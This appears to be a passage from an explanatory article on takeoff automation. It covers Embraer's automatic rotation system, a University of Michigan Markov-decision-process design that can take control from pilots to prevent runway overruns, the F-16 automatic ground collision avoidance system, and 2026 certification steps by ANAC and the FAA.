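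In FlightGlobal's *Embraer underlines safety aspects of automatic rotation and take-off system* (2024), Embraer's head of engineering, Luis Carlos Affonso, says the system can cope with an engine failure and still rotate more precisely than a pilot usually would. It disengages if a pilot tries to raise the nose by hand. It also disengages after a single fault of its own, without a significant deviation, and leaves the pilot flying. GeekWeek's *Pierwszy taki samolot na świecie. Embraer E195-E2 startuje "bez pilota"* (2026) adds that the pilots can take over at any time and that a failure of the system does not require them to reject the takeoff.

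Affonso describes the standard procedures as "absolutely the same", apart from the manual rotation, which implies that the crew still decides whether to stop. If an engine fails below V1, a pilot has to close the thrust levers. If it fails above V1 and the crew continues, the computer raises the nose and flies the first part of the climb on the remaining engine. The system could make a correct Go decision easier to carry out, but it would not have prevented the captains at Fukuoka and Columbia from choosing to stop.

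Automatic rotation may even make it harder to decide to reject a takeoff in the rare case that the aircraft can't fly. The Ypsilanti captain discovered the jammed elevator by pulling on the control column and getting no response. Pilots using Embraer's system must train themselves not to pull. If the nose fails to rise, the system may have disengaged or the aircraft may be unable to fly, and a pilot can find out which only by taking over and pulling. At 250 feet per second, taking two seconds to do this would use 500 feet of runway. A clear announcement when the system disengages would shorten the delay, but a crew that has relied on the system for years may still be slow to suspect the controls.

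### A computer that chooses when to take over

A design from the University of Michigan comes much closer to trading authority. Balachandran and Atkins published it in 2017 to prevent loss of control. A program monitors the takeoff and normally does not intervene. When the danger becomes high enough, the program transfers control from the pilot to a second controller that takes the aircraft's limits into account, and later returns it to the pilot.

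They worked out when the program should switch using a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing a series of actions whose results are uncertain. It needs a list of possible states, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the aircraft got there.

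Each state in the Michigan model combines seven features.

| Feature | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Speed and distance along the runway | 16 |
| Pitch and height | 8 |
| Position across the runway and heading | 25 |
| Throttle: idle or maximum | 2 |
| Engines: all working, one failed or all failed | 3 |
| Controller the pilot has selected | 2 |
| Controller actually in charge | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 76,800 states. The first feature covers most of the Go/No Go problem. One curve shows the farthest point along the runway from which an aircraft at a given speed can still stop. Another shows the farthest point from which, at the same speed, it can still take off after losing an engine. The curves divide all combinations of speed and distance into four regions, where the aircraft can either stop or take off, only stop, only take off, or do neither. The aircraft must never enter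 the last region, and a third curve shows the minimum thrust that keeps it out.

The program can only leave control where it is or switch it. Whichever controller is in charge decides what to do with the throttle.

The program's rewards are all penalties. The larger ones are for overrunning the runway, striking the tail and leaving the side of the runway. Smaller ones discourage the program from taking control when the pilot has not asked it to, and from keeping control when the pilot wants it back. In the version that illustrates overruns, the weight on an overrun is 100 and the weight on switching is 0.4, so one overrun counts as much as 250 unwanted switches. Balachandran and Atkins tuned these weights by hand until the program favoured the pilot but still kept the aircraft safe.

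The probabilities come from simulated takeoffs. The simulated pilot corrects errors in pitch and heading after a delay. The length of the delay, the strength of the corrections and the speed at which the pilot raises the nose all vary at random.

The value of a state s is then

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

where R is the reward for taking action a, T is the probability of reaching state s′ next, and the sum covers all the possible next states. The discount factor γ makes later penalties count for less. It is 0.7 in the overrun version, so a penalty one step ahead counts for 70% of its full size. A computer calculates the values repeatedly until they settle, then stores the better action for every state in a table. During the takeoff the program only has to look up its present state.

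### What the Michigan program did

The resulting program leaves the pilot in control while the aircraft is inside the safe region by some margin. When an overrun becomes imminent, the program switches control to the second controller, which pulls the throttle back to idle.

The program handled tail strikes less well at first. When the simulated pilot raised the nose too far, the second controller lowered it, but the program then returned control immediately because the penalty for keeping it was high. Balachandran and Atkins compare this to antilock brakes that engage for a moment. They could remove the remaining risk of a tail strike by raising the penalty for one or by limiting the probability of reaching an unsafe state. When they set that limit to zero, the second controller kept control until the danger had passed.

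They then applied the method to the Emirates takeoff at Melbourne. In the simulation, the underpowered aircraft entered an unsafe combination of speed and distance. The program took control from the pilot and rejected the takeoff, and the aircraft stopped well before the end of the runway.

Unlike a computer following the simple V1 rule, the Michigan program could act at Melbourne because it tracked the aircraft's position as well as its speed. That improvement does not depend on who has authority, since a display like NASA's could have used the same information to warn the crew.

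The test is weaker evidence that the computer should have authority. It simulates only one accident and has no human participants. Balachandran and Atkins built the simulations so that unsafe states were more likely with the pilot in control, and they note that this may not always be true. Their model also assumes that the sensors and aircraft systems work normally, the weather adds no risk, and the aircraft's performance does not change.

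Under the assumption about sensors, the program always has correct information about whether an engine has failed. This removes the central difficulty in Inagaki's argument, which is that an alert may be false and the pilot has to judge it. Researchers can relax the assumption with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the computer works from the probability of each state instead of the true state. Some have used this method to design collision-avoidance warnings. Applying it to a takeoff roll would require the same estimates of false alerts and pilot error that Inagaki's model lacks.

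### One comparison or a series?

Inagaki compares the expected losses of different ways of deciding what to do after an alert sounds. A Markov decision process makes a new comparison at every step and accounts for what the computer could still do later. The two methods can produce different recommendations from the same figures.

Suppose a takeoff starts to go wrong well before V1. The pilot will correct the problem within one step in 80% of cases and never correct it in the other 20%. As in the Michigan example, an overrun counts as a loss of 100 and a switch of control as a loss of 0.4. If the computer can only take over now or leave the pilot in charge to the end, the expected loss is 0.4 if it takes over and 20 if it doesn't. The computer should therefore take over at once, although it would do so needlessly in four cases out of five.

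Now let the computer wait one step and take over only if the pilot has not corrected the problem. Let x be the chance that the problem persists and the delay has made it too late to help. The expected loss from waiting is

0.7 × [(0.2 − x) × 0.4 + 100x]

If x is 0.1%, this comes to about 0.13, so the computer should wait. If x is 1%, it comes to about 0.75, so the computer should take over immediately. The break-even point is just under 0.5%.

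Waiting therefore has value early in the roll, where Inagaki found that either the pilot or the computer might do better, but it has almost no value close to V1. If an alert sounds half a second before V1, a computer that waits one second will be too late to begin stopping in time, so the series of comparisons is reduced to the single comparison in Inagaki's model.

The Michigan method also includes a penalty for switching control, which Inagaki's five assumptions leave out. The penalty is fairly crude because Balachandran and Atkins chose the weights to produce the behaviour they wanted, though they suggest that experiments with people could guide the choice. It makes needless switches rarer, but the model has no state in which the pilot and the second controller work against each other, as happened at Nagoya.

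The version with constraints lets a designer cap the probability of an overrun directly. This avoids one objection to expected loss, that the designer must decide how many delays are as bad as one accident. The cap is useful only while some safe action remains, because changing who has control cannot save an aircraft that can neither stop on the runway nor take off.

### The fighter that pulls up by itself

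The closest working precedent for passing authority to a computer in an emergency is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on combat aircraft. It warns the pilot to pull up, then flies the recovery itself if the pilot does not respond. Inagaki explains that it does not intervene if the pilot pulls up hard enough.

The US Air Force has used the automatic system on F-16 fighters since 2014 and credits it with saving several pilots, including a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn. Human-centred automation guarantees the pilot final authority, but an unconscious pilot cannot use it. These cases are therefore strong evidence that the computer should sometimes take control without being asked.

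Because the ground does not move, the computer can predict the collision and choose when to warn the pilot, which leaves time to wait for a response before acting. Suppose a fighter is diving at 400 feet per second and needs 1,500 feet to pull out. A warning at 3,100 feet gives the pilot four seconds to respond, and the computer can still save the aircraft if the pilot does not. An engine can fail without such notice, four seconds before V1 or half a second before it, and the designer cannot move the warning earlier.

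Pulling up is also the right response at any point in the dive, whereas stopping for an engine failure becomes the wrong response at V1.

Mistakes are easier to undo in the air as well. If the fighter's computer pulls up when there was no danger, the pilot loses some height margin or a target and then flies on, though a sudden climb could be dangerous in formation or in combat. If an airliner's computer brakes just before V1, the pilot cannot safely resume the takeoff. The fighter pilot's inaction is also better evidence for the computer, because someone who keeps diving at the ground after a warning is probably unconscious or disoriented, while an airline pilot's inaction after an engine alert is ambiguous.

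The fighter system is therefore a better precedent for a computer that keeps an aircraft flying than for one that stops it. Even then the match is imperfect, because the fighter's computer usually acts when the pilot has not, while a computer enforcing Go after V1 would have to block the pilot from rejecting the takeoff.

### What regulators allow in 2026

Regulators have long allowed some automation close to the runway. The FAA's 1997 rule, *Revision to Minimum Altitudes for the Use of an Autopilot*, let airlines use approved autopilots below 500 feet during takeoff and initial climb if the FAA authorised it in their operations specifications. Automatic rotation needed more than this authorisation, because the performance standards assumed that a pilot would raise the nose at a predetermined speed.

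ANAC dealt with this in Resolution No. 812 of 21 September 2026, which set a special condition for variations in the rotation speed when software raises the nose. According to Charpentreau, the agency can apply the same requirements to other aircraft. *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* (Ryan, 2026) covers the special conditions the FAA proposed in October, which were not yet final despite the headline. They address errors in the rotation speed caused by inaccurate sensors and system tolerances, and the public comment period closed on 27 November, according to AVweb's *Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification*.

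Embraer's applications to the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) were still open at the start of December 2026, according to Up in the Sky's *Deze Embraer kan straks zelf opstijgen* (2026). The Rio Times' *Embraer Wins Approval for Automatic Takeoff* (2026) reported that Embraer had not said when the system would enter service or how much runway it saves.

A flight with only one pilot would need something else to watch the instruments and call V1 during takeoff. US airline rules require at least two pilots. Research for EASA concluded in 2025 that manufacturers could not yet show that leaving one pilot alone at the controls in cruise was as safe as having two there. The proposal it studied kept both pilots in the cockpit for takeoff.

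Alves and colleagues started from how two pilots work together and asked what an automated system would have to do to replace one. They warn that the human and the machine may assess the aircraft's state differently. During a takeoff roll, a second pilot may notice the difference, but a single pilot would have to detect it alone in the same second or two. Reduced crews therefore strengthen the case for a computer that can act near V1, but also remove a person who could recognise when the computer is wrong.

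A manufacturer that wanted a computer to reject takeoffs would face a harder version of the problem ANAC solved for rotation. If regulators let it replace the pilot's one-second reaction time in the V1 calculation with a computer's tenth of a second, an aircraft moving at 250 feet per second would need about 225 feet less runway.

That saving could attract airlines that showed little interest in takeoff monitors. Embraer markets automatic takeoff largely as a way to carry more payload or fuel from short runways, and AVweb reports that the US airline Avelo cited the system among its reasons for ordering 50 E195-E2s. But an airline that used the 225 feet to carry more weight would no longer have them as a safety margin. If the computer failed during the roll and the pilot had to make the decision, the aircraft could be too heavy to stop in the distance left.
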